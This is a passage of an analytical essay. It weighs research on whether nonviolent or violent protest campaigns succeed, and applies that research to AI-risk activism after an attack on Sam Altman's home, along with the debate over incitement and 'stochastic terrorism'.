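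Nonviolent and violent campaigns have both succeeded less often lately. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

A guerrilla war with thousands of fighters is a poor guide to what a lone attacker might achieve. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) offers somewhat more relevant evidence. Abrahms examined 28 groups that the American government listed as foreign terrorist organisations, and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. Those that mostly attacked civilians did worst. Abrahms suggests that attacks on civilians lead the public to conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated aims. But groups on such a list may have unusually ambitious aims, which would lower their success rate whatever methods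 they used.

Experiments can test more directly how violence affects public support. In a typical experiment, some participants read about a movement that uses peaceful methods, others read about one that uses violence, and all of them say how much they support the movement they read about. Because participants are assigned at random, a difference in support must come from the version they read or from chance. *Social Movement Strategy (Nonviolent vs. Violent) and the Garnering of Third-Party Support* (Orazani et al., 2021), a meta-analysis that combines the results of separate studies, found that nonviolent movements won more support from people outside the conflict.

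*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, even when they sympathised with the cause. They thought the tactics immoral and felt they had less in common with the activists. These results suggest that more violent tactics, such as firebombing, are also unlikely to win support.

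People may not vote the way they answer questionnaires, so evidence from real votes is useful. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Newspapers covered these protests mainly as a matter of civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, the coverage turned to crime and disorder.

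Counties with riots may have differed from other counties in other ways, so Wasow used rain to isolate the effect of the riots. Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, but fewer people riot when it rains, and rain in April shouldn't otherwise affect how people vote in November. Wasow compared wetter and drier places and estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, and probably gave Richard Nixon the presidency. The range is wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the method fails if rainy counties were already moving in a different political direction from drier ones.

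A later riot, in Los Angeles in 1992, seems to have had a different result. It began when a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, compared votes there before and after the riot. They found that support for spending on public schools rose and more people registered as Democrats. A riot by thousands of people can draw attention to a grievance that many voters already recognise, but a lone attack on a businessman's home probably could not.

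### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Researchers often publish experiments that find a difference and abandon those that don't. Suppose twenty teams run the same experiment, eight find that violence reduces support, twelve find no effect, and only the eight publish. A meta-analysis of the published studies would exaggerate the effect. Statistical checks can suggest that studies are missing, but they can't recover the results. Feinberg and colleagues registered three of their six experiments in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to get the desired answer. Other teams could still have left contrary results unpublished.

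Classifying real campaigns is harder, because many mixed violent and nonviolent methods. Chenoweth and Stephan count the Iranian revolution of 1979 as nonviolent, although armed rebels fought the Shah's troops in its last days. They also count the final campaign against apartheid as nonviolent, although the African National Congress had an armed wing. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Kadivar and Ketchley found that riots in undemocratic countries were associated with a greater chance of political reform, and that many movements people remember as peaceful included some rioting.

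People may also rename violence after it succeeds. Americans call their own armed revolt the War of Independence, but if it had failed, it would probably be called a rebellion. If historians remember the winners as more peaceful than they were, nonviolence will look more effective than it was. About 106 of the 323 campaigns were classified as nonviolent, and about 56 of those succeeded. If ten of those successes really belonged in the violent group, the success rates would be roughly 48% for nonviolent campaigns and 29% for violent ones. The gap would shrink from 27 points to 19, so mislabelling would have to be very common to remove it.

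Even so, violent campaigns may fail more often because they start in worse conditions, rather than because of their methods. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this by comparing campaigns against similar governments, but no dataset records everything that makes a government hard to defeat.

In two experiments with 2,772 participants, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people who read about a faction with radical tactics, such as destroying property, then gave more support to a moderate faction of the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. An attack may not help a group like PauseAI in the same way, since the participants had clear descriptions of two separate factions, whereas in April reporters immediately asked PauseAI to explain its connection to a man who had posted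 on its forum. In a 2015 study of real campaigns, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed group fighting alongside a nonviolent movement had no consistent direct effect on the movement's success, and that such movements tended to attract fewer participants.

The campaign against superintelligence also differs from most of those in the studies because it aims to get several rival governments to sign and keep a treaty, not to overthrow one. A march in London may have no influence on Beijing. Most people who joined campaigns against dictators had suffered under their rule, while the harm that AI campaigners fear has not happened. The American civil rights movement is perhaps the closest match because it wanted new laws from an existing government, but its supporters could point to injustices that anyone could see on television.

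These studies measure how a movement gets what it wants, so they also provide no evidence on whether the treaty would work once governments had signed it. Peaceful protest helped to win the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but federal officials then had to enforce it. Nobody can cite Chenoweth and Stephan to show that airstrikes would succeed or fail.

### Whether talk of airstrikes causes attacks

Two days after the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" needed to look seriously at "what they have helped incite". American law defines incitement much more narrowly. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if he intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An article that asks governments to negotiate and enforce a treaty is far from meeting this test.

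Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a follower takes extreme action.

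Writers who make this argument about other movements often call it "stochastic terrorism", meaning that a speaker can make violence more likely across a large audience, although nobody can predict who will commit it. Suppose a message reaches 10 million people and raises each one's chance of attacking somebody from one in 100 million to one in 10 million. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to one, even though practically everyone in the audience remains peaceful.

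The example also shows why the charge is hard to prove. Even without the message, the chance of at least one attack would be about one in ten, and commentators choose which message to blame after they learn who the attacker was. Critics of the term add that it could cover almost any alarming claim, including true ones about climate change or a dangerous medicine. Some people replied to Krishnan that AI executives have also said the technology could cause disaster. Altman, the victim of the attack, is one of those executives, so a rule against frightening people about AI would have to apply to him too.

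No study seems to have tested whether proposing lawful force leads anyone to use unlawful force. The closest research is on other kinds of speech. In Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014), political messages with violent metaphors such as "fight" increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. The study measured opinions, and very few people who hold such opinions ever attack anyone.

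In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostile posts about refugees increased on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose most in towns where more people used Facebook. The pattern disappeared during internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that the posts caused some of the attacks. This is good evidence that online speech can lead to violence, but those posts expressed hostility to a group of people, whereas the TIME article asked states to enforce a rule against a kind of computing.

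The evidence prosecutors have disclosed about Moreno-Gama fits Weiss-Blatt's accusation better than the one about airstrikes. According to court filings, he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction", so the fear that Yudkowsky and others spread was apparently among his reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of his document describes threats against executives and investors but does not mention treaties or military action. If he was psychotic, as his lawyers say, he might have fixated on another danger if he had never heard of this one. Someone who followed Yudkowsky's whole argument would conclude that attacking Altman was useless, but a frightened reader may accept the warning and ignore the rest.

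People who warn that AI is dangerous can take precautions against violence without withdrawing the warning. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he said that arguments about such high stakes can be mistaken for a justification of extreme action, and that preventing this takes constant effort. PauseAI, for example, vets its volunteers, though anyone could post on its public forum.

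Mauro Lubrano, who studies violent opposition to technology at the University of Bath, warns against treating groups that want regulation as violent extremists. He says the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks peaceful protest gives people "something other than violence to do". If she is right, a public campaign for an enforceable treaty might prevent some attacks, though it might also provoke others, and nobody has measured either effect.
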